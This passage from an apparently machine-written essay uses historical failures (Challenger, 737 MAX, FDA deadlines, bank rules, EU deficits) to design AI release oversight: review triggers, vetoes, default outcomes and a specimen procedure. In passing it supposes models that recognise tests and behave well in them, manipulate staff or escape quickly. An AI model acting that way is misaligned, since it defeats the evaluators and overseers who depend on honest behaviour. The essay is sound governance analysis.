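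The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People accept a small departure from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, lists two causes besides the launch schedule: knowledge stayed within separate groups, and people explained away unwelcome test results.

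The Rogers Commission was harsher, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. The two accounts are compatible, since years of accepted damage could make a warning about O-rings sound like an old worry, and Thiokol's managers could then give way in half an hour because the customer was displeased. Vaughan's account is more troubling for process designers, because punishing rule-breakers does little good if people think they are following the rules. NASA repeated the pattern by accepting foam strikes on many shuttle flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing in 2003.

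An AI developer could drift in the same way if its monitors often catch models getting around restrictions and no serious harm follows. But NASA's engineers knew which part worried them, and they could recover the boosters after each flight and measure the damage. A developer may have no comparable measurement of how close a model came to causing harm. NASA also had no rival about to launch, so waiting would have hurt it less than it might hurt a developer.

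### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before airlines may fly a new aircraft, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft meets safety standards. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them.

Boeing was in a hurry with the 737 MAX because Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient plane. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required such training. So Boeing had a reason to play down anything that made the MAX handle differently from older 737s, including MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the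 pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS by misleading the group responsible for training requirements.

The FAA granted the certificate on 8 March 2017, treating the MAX as the twelfth variant of the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

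The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane "was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. The FAA had delegated checks to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the respondents who did those checks reported undue pressure.

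The FAA also had a warning between the crashes, when its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019, two days after the second crash, many other countries had already grounded the plane, but the FAA still said it had found no basis for doing so. It was waiting for proof that the MAX was unsafe, even though in 2017 Boeing had to show that the plane was safe.

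Delegation alone does not explain the disaster. US airlines had flown for years under similar arrangements, and in the decade before the grounding only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. The manufacturer's engineers often know more than the regulator's, and most of their checks are routine. The arrangement failed on a question where the answer affected a commercial promise and Boeing withheld relevant information.

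AI developers do much of their own testing for similar reasons, and have a similar stake in the results. The main difference is that the FAA could refuse to certify the plane or later ground it, while no US agency has a comparable power designed for AI models. Aviation also has detailed technical standards developed over decades, so investigators could say which assumptions about MCAS were wrong. In frontier AI, experts still disagree about what a developer should have assumed.

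### Drug reviews before a deadline

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no firm deadlines when it reviewed new drugs, and patients and companies complained about the wait. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. The usual goal was to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or within six for drugs that offered a major improvement. Missing the goal put the agency's fee income at risk, but a late decision did not automatically put a drug on the market.

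The deadlines sped up decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems, meaning that the FDA later required its most severe label warning or the drug left the market for safety reasons.

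The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. A deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five of the warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results:

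| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved, 1993–2005 | 88 | 226 |
| Serious safety problems, first published | 14% | 3% |
| Serious safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |

The correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages also correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a dispute over a few warnings matters a lot.

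A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. This peak did not appear before Congress introduced the deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved after 1992, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure is less certain because few drugs are withdrawn.

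Difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing drugs that were similar in other recorded respects, and still found the link. But they could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so they could not rule out unrecorded differences. Deadline pressure could plausibly explain the link, because reviewers write the label at the end, and a hurried label could omit a warning that doctors need. In a 2003 government survey, some FDA staff complained of a rush to finish the label.

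Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients also suffer while a useful drug awaits approval. Their evidence concerns decisions bunched at the end of a review, not fast reviews in general. If an AI evaluator has three days to test a model, the whole review may be as rushed as the end of a drug review. The comparison is also weaker because a drug stays the same after approval and doctors report its side effects for years, while newer AI models soon replace old ones.

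### Bank rules that force regulators to act

In the 1980s, American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Most did not, and the delay raised the cost to taxpayers, which came to more than $120 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with rules called prompt corrective action, which took away some of the regulators' freedom to wait.

The rules sort banks into bands by their capital, which is roughly the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank in the first band that counts as too low must produce a recovery plan, and faces limits on its growth and on payments to shareholders. In the lowest band, where capital is 2 per cent of assets or less, regulators must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days. A regulator worried about angry customers or local politicians can say that the law requires it to act.

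The financial crisis of 2008 was the first severe test of the rules. A 2011 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that regulators had used them about ten times as often as before the crisis. But every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund that insures deposits. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had never been through the process.

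The main weakness was that capital is a late signal. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $6 million in capital. House prices fall, and builders will never repay $8 million of what they owe. The bank is already insolvent, but its accounts may show capital of 6 per cent until the builders miss payments and the bank writes down the loans. By the time the figure falls to 2 per cent, it may be too late to save the bank. The GAO found that measures of earnings and ready cash helped predict failures, and did better at identifying banks that failed without triggering the rules. Regulators had the power to act on these signs but did not do so consistently.

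The rules may still have helped. Banks in trouble tend to lose money whatever regulators do, and nobody can observe how the crisis would have gone under the old system. Regulators told the GAO that the rules gave them leverage over weak banks and served as a backstop. The rules did more to limit delay once capital had fallen than to make regulators act before it fell.

A confirmed AI incident, like a fall in a bank's capital, shows that something has already gone wrong. An earlier sign, such as a growing number of unexplained alarms during training, leaves more time to act but will produce more false alarms. Bank supervisors can test early signs against records of thousands of banks, including many that failed. AI has no comparable record, so a developer or regulator would have to act on early signs before knowing how well they predict disaster.

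### Ministers who judged one another

Countries that adopted the euro agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Germany had pressed for strict enforcement in the 1990s, because it feared that other governments would borrow too much. The procedure had several steps:

1. The European Commission reports that a country's deficit is too high.
2. The finance ministers decide whether they agree, and set a deadline for correcting it.
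3. If the country does too little, the ministers can give it formal notice to make specific cuts.
4. If it still does not comply, they can require a deposit, which may later become a fine.

By 2003 Germany and France both had deficits of about 4 per cent of GDP. Their economies were weak, and cutting spending or raising taxes would have been unpopular. The Commission recommended the third step for both. On 25 November the ministers rejected the recommendations and put the procedure on hold, in return for promises that both countries would get below 3 per cent by 2005. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the suspension.

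A country could not vote on its own case, but Germany could vote on France's and France on Germany's. When France's case came up, the ministers entitled to vote had 60 weighted votes, and formal notice needed 40. Germany and Italy had ten each, so they could block it with the support of any one other country. France and Italy could block notice to Germany in the same way. Every other minister also knew that their own country might later face the same procedure.

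The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court ruled that they could decline to adopt a recommendation but could not replace the procedure with an arrangement of their own. It therefore annulled the suspension but did not order the ministers to give formal notice. Neither country paid a fine. Germany's deficit was still above 3 per cent in 2005, and that year the governments relaxed the rules by allowing more exceptions and longer deadlines.

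The ministers had a reasonable economic argument, since large budget cuts can make a slump worse. Even the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the rules "stupid" the year before. But Portugal had raised taxes to correct its deficit after breaching the limit, and smaller countries could fairly ask whether the exception depended on an economy's weakness or its size.

In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule on penalties, so that a proposed fine takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it. The EU was still reluctant to punish its members. In 2016 the Commission itself proposed cancelling the fines that Spain and Portugal faced, and the ministers agreed.

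This case is most relevant to agreements between states, where the countries judging a violation will often be allies or rivals of the accused, or may later be judged by it. Politics also slowed the nuclear agency's action against Iran, although the agency's board could act by majority vote. The comparison is limited because a government can correct an excessive deficit later, at some cost, which gave ministers room to be lenient. They might be stricter about an AI model that threatened their own citizens, or they might find it even harder to punish a country that controlled such a model.

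### What recurs, and what does not

| Case | Who had to prove what | How late the signal was | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers had to prove danger | Damage visible only after each flight | Managers responsible for the launch schedule |
| 737 MAX | Boeing before certification; critics after the first crash | Clearest warning was a crash | Partly Boeing's own employees |
| Drug deadlines | Companies had to show safety throughout | Some harms appeared only after sale | An agency whose fees depended on speed |
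| Bank capital | Low capital was enough to require action | Often after the bank was beyond rescue | Public regulators |
| EU deficits | A two-thirds majority had to support action | Figures describe past borrowing | Governments that might be accused next |

Signals came late in all five cases, though only the bank evidence compares the official trigger with possible earlier ones. On the night before Challenger's launch, and between the two 737 MAX crashes, people who wanted to stop flights had to prove that flying was unsafe. That burden of proof was decisive for Challenger and kept the 737 MAX flying. The EU's voting rule had a similar effect, because a country could escape formal notice without persuading most ministers that its deficit was acceptable. In three cases, the decision-makers included people or governments with a direct stake in the answer. The FDA's stake was weaker, because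 its fees depended on meeting deadlines and not on approving any particular drug.

Other lessons have narrower support. The evidence linking last-minute decisions to later harm comes only from drug reviews. Accepted deviation is best documented at NASA, and the second example, Columbia, comes from the same agency. The bank rules, also a single case, suggest that a legal duty can overcome regulators' reluctance to act but still produce poor results if the trigger is wrong.

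Challenger, the 737 MAX and the EU vote are also a biased sample, because they are famous for what went wrong. Commissions don't study launches that a rule sensibly delayed, so a list of failures can make rules look weaker than they are. The drug and bank studies are less prone to this bias because they also covered drugs that proved safe and banks that survived.

One rule did hold before the Challenger disaster. On 27 January, the day before, NASA called off the launch because crosswinds exceeded the limit for an emergency landing. The schedule and most of the managers were the same as for the launch the next day. That night, Mulloy warned that seas were too rough for ships to recover the boosters promptly. The conditions exceeded a limit, but it was only advisory, and the programme manager decided to go ahead. There was no limit for the temperature of the O-rings. This suggests that binding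 limits hold up better under pressure, although wind is easier to measure than the condition of a rubber seal, and a one-day delay was a minor setback.

A rule at the FDA held under heavier pressure in 1960 and 1961. A company wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the law allowed it to do so after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times pressing for approval. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given out pills for trials. Because the company could sell the drug if the agency did nothing,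 a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out without breaking any rule.

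## Which design features make a process harder to break?

Larch, the hypothetical developer, could have shipped its flawed model without breaking a rule, because every part of its process weakened slightly under pressure. Designers have remedies for most of these weaknesses, but every remedy has drawbacks, and the evidence for some is limited.

### Triggers and the burden of proof

If only one trigger can start a review, people can avoid the review by arguing that the trigger has not been met. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes three triggers. Staff would report on a model at regular intervals, each time its effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever it showed a capability on a fixed list. Nobody can dispute whether a scheduled date has arrived, and the list covers abilities that appear suddenly between reports. The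 threshold for reporting is well below the threshold for stopping, so a first report commits people to little.

Early triggers have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google DeepMind model to set off the company's early warning for chemical and biological risks, and that the company added safeguards. This is evidence that an early trigger can prompt precautions, but not that it can stop a release. Early triggers also produce false alarms, so they should require only a small response, such as a test within a week. Otherwise, staff will learn to ignore them.

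A warning also has to reach someone who can act. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified account that, within a year, it cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still rehearses, aiming to deliver a message in less than ten minutes. These drills show whether anyone responds to a warning, but they take up staff time and improve the speed of the message more than the quality of the decision that follows.

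Putting the burden of proof on the developer guards against what happened the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers found themselves having to prove that launching was unsafe. The rules must then say what evidence is good enough. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, ranks evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He puts a broadly accepted safety case with testing near the top. Much lower, he puts cases where a model behaved dangerously and its developer patched only that behaviour. He considers this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible. A developer that does not understand the fault cannot know how many similar ones remain.

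The burden of proof means little unless somebody can rule that the developer has not met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer's framework that called for proven safeguards before deployment but offered no proof and did not mention outside verification. A strict burden also delays safe models, perhaps for a long time if nobody yet knows how to show that they are safe.

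### If nobody decides in time

Suppose a deadline arrives before a model's review is finished. Suppose also that 5 per cent of models in this position are dangerous, and that holding a model until its review ends loses 10 units of benefit. If a dangerous model does *H* units of harm, releasing models at the deadline causes an average of 0.05*H* units of harm per model, compared with the 10 units lost by holding each one. Holding is better when *H* exceeds 200, assuming that further review finds the danger.

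If the review would find only half of the dangers, *H* has to exceed 400 for holding to be better. If it would find them all but take three times as long and cost three times as much, *H* has to exceed 600. But a review may be late because the testers saw something odd, and if 15 per cent of unfinished cases are dangerous, *H* only has to exceed about 67. A harm of 200 is only 20 times the cost of the delay. A model that might help someone start an epidemic would easily exceed that, but a slightly better translation tool would not.

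Each default gives somebody a reason to stall. If silence means release, Larch can answer questions slowly or send the evaluators thousands of pages on day 20. A timid official can also let the deadline pass to avoid signing the approval. If silence means the model waits, the developer has good reason to hurry, but the reviewers have less, because people blame officials more often for harm from a product they approved than for benefits that never arrived. Anyone who wants the model stopped can also keep raising new objections.

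American law has examples of both default approval and default denial when an agency misses a deadline. Under *N.H. Rev. Stat. § 541-A:29-a* in New Hampshire, a late application counts as approved unless the applicant has agreed in writing to an extension. In *Bradbury Memorial Nursing Home v. Tall Pines Manor Associates*, a dispute over permission for a health facility, the procedures manual required denial if the department ran out of time. The court called this a "Draconian consequence" and read the rule differently, although a separate opinion maintained that the wording was clear. A default that penalizes an applicant for an agency's delay may not survive in court unless the legislature states it plainly and gives the applicant some remedy.

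One remedy is a court order requiring a decision, which some courts routinely issue once an agency has missed a deadline set by Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. The legal scholar Sant'Ambrogio (2012) would go further and make the agency justify its delay once it has begun substantive work on a decision. Either measure gives reviewers a reason to finish without giving the developer a reason to stall. The developer's own stalling is simpler to address, by pausing the review deadline while the developer owes the reviewers an answer.

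A default can also be something between release and waiting. In Massachusetts, draft rules for clean energy projects provide for "constructive approval" if the board misses its deadline, and define in advance what such a permit contains. A late AI review could similarly lead to a limited release. Suppose a release to vetted customers loses 3 units of benefit, instead of the 10 lost by holding, and allows a tenth of the harm of full release. Its average loss is 3 + 0.005*H*, which is lower than that of full release when *H* is above about 67, and lower than that of holding when *H* is below 1,400. For the most dangerous models, holding is still best. Holding is also the only safe default for publishing a model's weights, because weights can't be published in a limited way.

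### How many people should be able to say no?

Adding more checkers guards against one person's mistake. If three checkers each miss 20 per cent of dangers, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same danger only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But a shared cause could make all three miss a danger. For example, the model might recognise tests and behave well in them, or the developer might give them all the same three days to finish. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, all three miss the same danger about 10.7 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008).

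Hiring more evaluators hardly helps, since even a hundred would miss 10 per cent. Halving the chance of a shared blind spot would cut the share missed to about 5.8 per cent. Larch would therefore gain more from an evaluator who uses different methods, such as interviewing staff or studying the model's internal workings, than from a fourth who runs similar tests.

More checkers also means more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe models, and any one of them can veto a release, they stop 27 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9³). Requiring more than one objection changes both kinds of error:

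| Objections needed to stop a model | Dangers missed if independent | Dangers missed with the shared blind spot | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Two | 10.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 48.8% | 53.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that the checkers have the shared blind spot. If a single veto is enough to stop a model, they stop about 45 dangerous models and 257 safe ones. Roughly six in seven stops are then mistakes, and managers would soon disregard vetoes. If two checkers must object, they stop about 40 dangerous models and 27 safe ones. If a mistaken stop does 10 units of harm, as before, the single veto is better than requiring two objections only when a dangerous model does more than about 530 units of harm.

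A designer can set different rules for short and long stops. One person's objection could be enough for a stop of a day or two, when a mistake does little harm, while a longer stop would need more people to agree.

### Separate jobs and separate money

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. They therefore decide which risks society should tolerate, even though their own conduct is in question.

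A company can also concentrate roles in one person. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it, oversees how staff carry it out and receives reports of violations. Anthropic limits the problem by letting staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It would be safer still if someone who does not approve models interpreted the rules.

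The drawback of separation is that people stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that in a 1983 report the National Research Council called for a clear distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but did not recommend separate staff because it feared this would hamper communication. She would still separate the staff, but have the teams meet weekly. At NASA, news of the O-ring damage stayed within separate groups, so whoever makes the final decision should be able to read everything and question anyone.

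Separating jobs achieves little if the same company pays for all of them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers who are related to, in a relationship with or living with one of its employees. It also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earned 90 per cent of its income from AI developers.

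The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under Anthropic's June plan for federal law, evaluators would be rated and assigned to prevent "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding and access. A levy on all developers could provide the funding. But whoever runs the fund would have power over the evaluators, and a legislature that disliked their findings could cut the money.

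### Overrides, appeals and changes to the rules

When a process is strict, people under pressure look to its exceptions. Requiring whoever grants an exception to publish the reasons makes that person accountable for them. Anthropic has a similar requirement for when it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because of its rivals. Its Risk Report must then compare its rivals' models and safeguards with its own, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and seek regulation. Williams and Freund see this as a way for the company to signal that the overall risk is unacceptable even as it proceeds.

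There is little evidence that publication alone prevents a bad override. Publication probably works better before the override takes effect, when an employee, a board member or a judge can still object. Larch's rules allowed a month for publication, which was too long for anyone to object in time. If some of the reasons are secret, a judge can read those in private.

An override should also expire on the same terms as an emergency order. Otherwise, overrides can become routine, as NASA's waivers of its launch constraint did.

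Appeals protect developers from arbitrary officials and can protect employees from their managers. Hastings-Woodhouse bases her proposal on a process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, considers a technical objection. In her proposal, dissenters can stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case, and they can appeal the result. She notes that agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite rules against it. In a team of six, colleagues may still guess who complained. Appeals also take time, so the rules have to specify what happens to the AI model in the meantime. If the panel's decision stays in force until the appeal ends, nobody can gain a few weeks of sales just by appealing.

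A company can also avoid a strict rule by changing it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A waiting period would have given critics time to respond to the withdrawal of the pause commitment before it took effect, but it would also have delayed improvements such as the April change that let the trust request outside reviews.

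Companies should delay only the changes that loosen a rule, and keep the old rule for any model already under review. An outside body should decide which changes count as loosening, because this can be disputed. For example, Anthropic specified in July that steady progress does not cross its automated research threshold, and the company and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether that clarified the rule or weakened it. The drawback of the delay is that a rule everyone knows is too strict may stay in force for another three months.

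### Fixed rules or judgment?

A fixed rule leaves a hurried manager little to argue about, and outsiders can see when a company breaks it. But the people who write the rule can't foresee everything, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Decision-makers who can use their own judgment can deal with unforeseen cases, but others can put pressure on them.

Anthropic defends flexibility by arguing that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Saunders leans toward rules instead. He thinks that people who simply choose the action with the best expected consequences overlook how biased or misinformed they may be, and that they should ask what rule they would want anyone in their position to follow.

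Anthropic's recent commitments include both approaches. Its 14-day wait leaves little to judgment, since it covers "each model that advances the frontier", in the wording Häggström quotes. Anthropic will also extend the delay to its next training run beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That decision depends entirely on judgment, and Anthropic will make it as a newly listed company whose shares fell below their offer price in late November, according to The Straits Times.

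Graduated responses combine fixed rules with some discretion. The rules set out a series of measures and the minimum one for each trigger, and people may choose a stricter measure but not a milder one. The series might start with closer monitoring, followed by a block on one technique or group of customers, then a ban on using the model to build its successor, and finally a complete stop. Officials are more likely to act early when the first step causes little disruption. In June 2026, the US government had prepared no measures between a request and a shutdown.

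When a process sets out a series of steps, people may take the first and stay there. A time limit helps, for example by requiring the next step if nobody has explained the problem within two weeks. Häggström's objection to slowing AI development also applies to the lower steps. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 isn't enough and the driver has to stop. If he is right about how suddenly disaster could come, the lower steps only delay it. A series of steps therefore suits dangers that come with some warning, and the decision-maker must be free to go straight to the last step.

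### A government project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking) safer if the US government took it over and ran it as one project. She does not argue for or against such a takeover.

At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows this idea and proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat looked credible, they would take it to the project's board within several more hours, and keeping the halt in place would need increasingly senior approval.

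The project would also stop at set points:

1. before the main training run
2. after it, before further training
3. before staff use the model in their own work
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and the board could let them continue only by a supermajority. The board would consist of civilians with technical expertise, appointed much as the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are, and its decisions would be binding by law. Two separate teams would audit the safety work and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A third body would track foreign rivals, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

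The design addresses most of the failures above, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that it has drawbacks. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a far more advanced model, and concludes that her rules would probably lead to pauses. She also notes that an insider could use a halt as sabotage. She suggests instead letting staff request a halt that another team must review quickly, but that might be too slow if a model escaped within minutes.

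The board is the part most exposed to politics. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so appointing board members the way commissioners are appointed would not guarantee their independence. Choosing the experts would be contentious too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with the basic ideas strongly predicted how seriously they took the risk. Opponents would say such a board was stacked, though its supporters would consider it well informed. The project would end competition between American companies but not the race with China, and that race is the more likely reason for a president to want the board out of the way.

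### Principles for people in a race

Saunders offers eight principles rather than a specific organisational structure. The first two concern dangerous decisions. A developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can, and at least involve people with no stake in the outcome. It should impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of net benefit.

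Four more principles apply to anyone who justifies a risky step by the need to win. They should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing, such as a comfortable lead. They should also find out how close the rival is, weigh how much worse its victory would be, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The last two principles are to keep power away from unaccountable people and to notice when one can no longer live up to the other principles.

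The written exit conditions are the most useful addition to companies' current procedures. A company in a race can always find a reason to continue, but a condition written a year earlier is harder to reinterpret. If a condition is met, a laboratory could stop making models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable. Saunders does not expect it to stop all work.

Saunders suggested that benefits should perhaps be ten times the risks, to allow for error. A commenter raised a good objection, imagining an American project with an 8 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, racing a Chinese one with a 50 per cent chance. The American project is about six times less likely to lose control, but the tenfold margin would still stop it. The commenter thought that responsible developers who followed the rule would probably not exist. Saunders partly retreated, suggesting something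 like 95 per cent confidence that a step does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. Another commenter cared less about the number than about how many disinterested people had studied the decision and whether they agreed. That is easier to check, since outsiders can count the reviewers and read their dissents.

Nothing enforces the principles except the conscience of the people who hold them. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. He and others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually resigned. He says many or all of those who spoke up have since left too.

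OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Saunders points out that the company could have fired a dissenting adviser and then silenced them. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those terms, and Anthropic's policy now forbids agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns.

### A specimen procedure

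The following procedure combines these features. It assumes a country whose legislature has made it law.

1. It covers starting a frontier training run, first use inside the company, any release including a preview, publication of weights, and use of a model to build its successor.
2. A review opens every three months, at each doubling of effective computing power, when any test run reaches the warning score, after a serious incident, or at an evaluator's request.
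3. The developer submits a safety case. An unfinished test leaves its claim unproved.
4. A fund that all developers pay into assigns two evaluators who use different methods. Their fee does not depend on what they find.
5. A panel of five decides within 45 days. The legislature, the courts and the national science academy choose its members, who have no stake in any developer. Approval takes three votes, or four for a step that nobody can reverse.
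6. The clock stops while the developer owes an answer. The panel may extend the deadline once, by 21 days, if it publishes which test is outstanding.
7. If there is still no decision, the developer may release the model to vetted customers, unless an evaluator's objection remains unanswered. Every other step waits. The developer may ask a court to order a decision within seven days.
8. Any evaluator or member of the technical staff can stop an activity for 24 hours. Two panel members can extend the stop to 14 days. Three can extend it further, by up to 60 days at a time.
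9. The panel may order closer monitoring, block a technique or group of users, forbid work on successors, or stop the model entirely. The law sets the minimum for each trigger.
10. One named minister can override the panel for 14 days, after publishing the reasons. A judge reads any secret part and must approve a renewal. No override covers an irreversible step.
11. The developer, an evaluator or an employee can appeal to a court within ten days. The panel's decision stands meanwhile.
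12. Stricter rules apply at once. Looser ones wait 90 days and never apply to a model already under review.
13. Everyone involved rehearses twice a year. The law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

### Three attempts to break it

On day 18, Larch's rival Birch again announces that it will launch the following week. Larch's managers can't use the earlier score of 58 per cent to avoid a review, because any run that reaches the warning score triggers one. They can't shorten the testing, call the release a preview or add an exception in time. The evaluators find the flaw on day 24, Larch repairs it, and the panel approves the model by day 45.

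Larch has lost about three weeks of sales. Birch has gone through the same review if it is under the same law, but if it is abroad, Larch has lost customers to a model that the panel never saw. Larch might accept that once, but after several such losses it would have good reason to move its laboratory or lobby for a weaker law.

Suppose one evaluator misses its deadline because its computers fail, and the panel extends the deadline to day 66. If the work is still unfinished then, only vetted customers get the model. An evaluator who wants more time could block even that limited release by filing a weak objection on day 65. Larch could then ask the court to order a decision, but the panel would have to decide within a week on the same poor evidence, so it might simply refuse approval.

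The panel votes three to two against releasing Larch 5, but the head of government wants it released before a trade summit. The minister overrides the refusal for 14 days and publishes the reasons. The public and a judge now know who accepted the risk, but 14 days may be enough for an attacker to exploit the flaw.

The head of government also has easier ways to get around the process. One is to promise Larch privately that nobody will prosecute if it releases the model without approval. To prevent this, the panel could hold a digital key that the model needs to run for customers, and evaluators could have the right to sue. Neither measure would stop a determined majority in the legislature, which can repeal an ordinary law, including its 90-day delay, in an afternoon.

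### Where it still fails

The specimen can't review a model that its developer hides, or stop an agent that does its damage before anyone notices. It could also give false assurance, because its checkers may share a blind spot. With the three checkers described earlier, any one of whom can veto, about one approved model in 1,700 would be dangerous if their mistakes were independent. With the shared blind spot, about one in 130 would be. The public would see the same certificate in both cases, and might take less care with a certified model than with an unchecked one.

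Audits of procedure would not reveal whether a company's tests miss the same danger each time. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and it specifies that the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". A company whose tests have this flaw could pass such a review, or an audit under the White House Accord. The panel could reduce the problem by secretly giving evaluators models with known faults and publishing how many of the faults they catch, although this would test only for faults that somebody thought to plant.

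The panel would also have a lot of power. Its five members could hold back one company's model while a rival's stayed on sale, and they would know more than almost anyone about what the strongest models can do. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine her board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she admits there is no sharp line between them. The specimen spreads appointments among three bodies and expires after three years. Both features make the panel harder to capture, but the expiry also gives its opponents a regular chance to abolish it.

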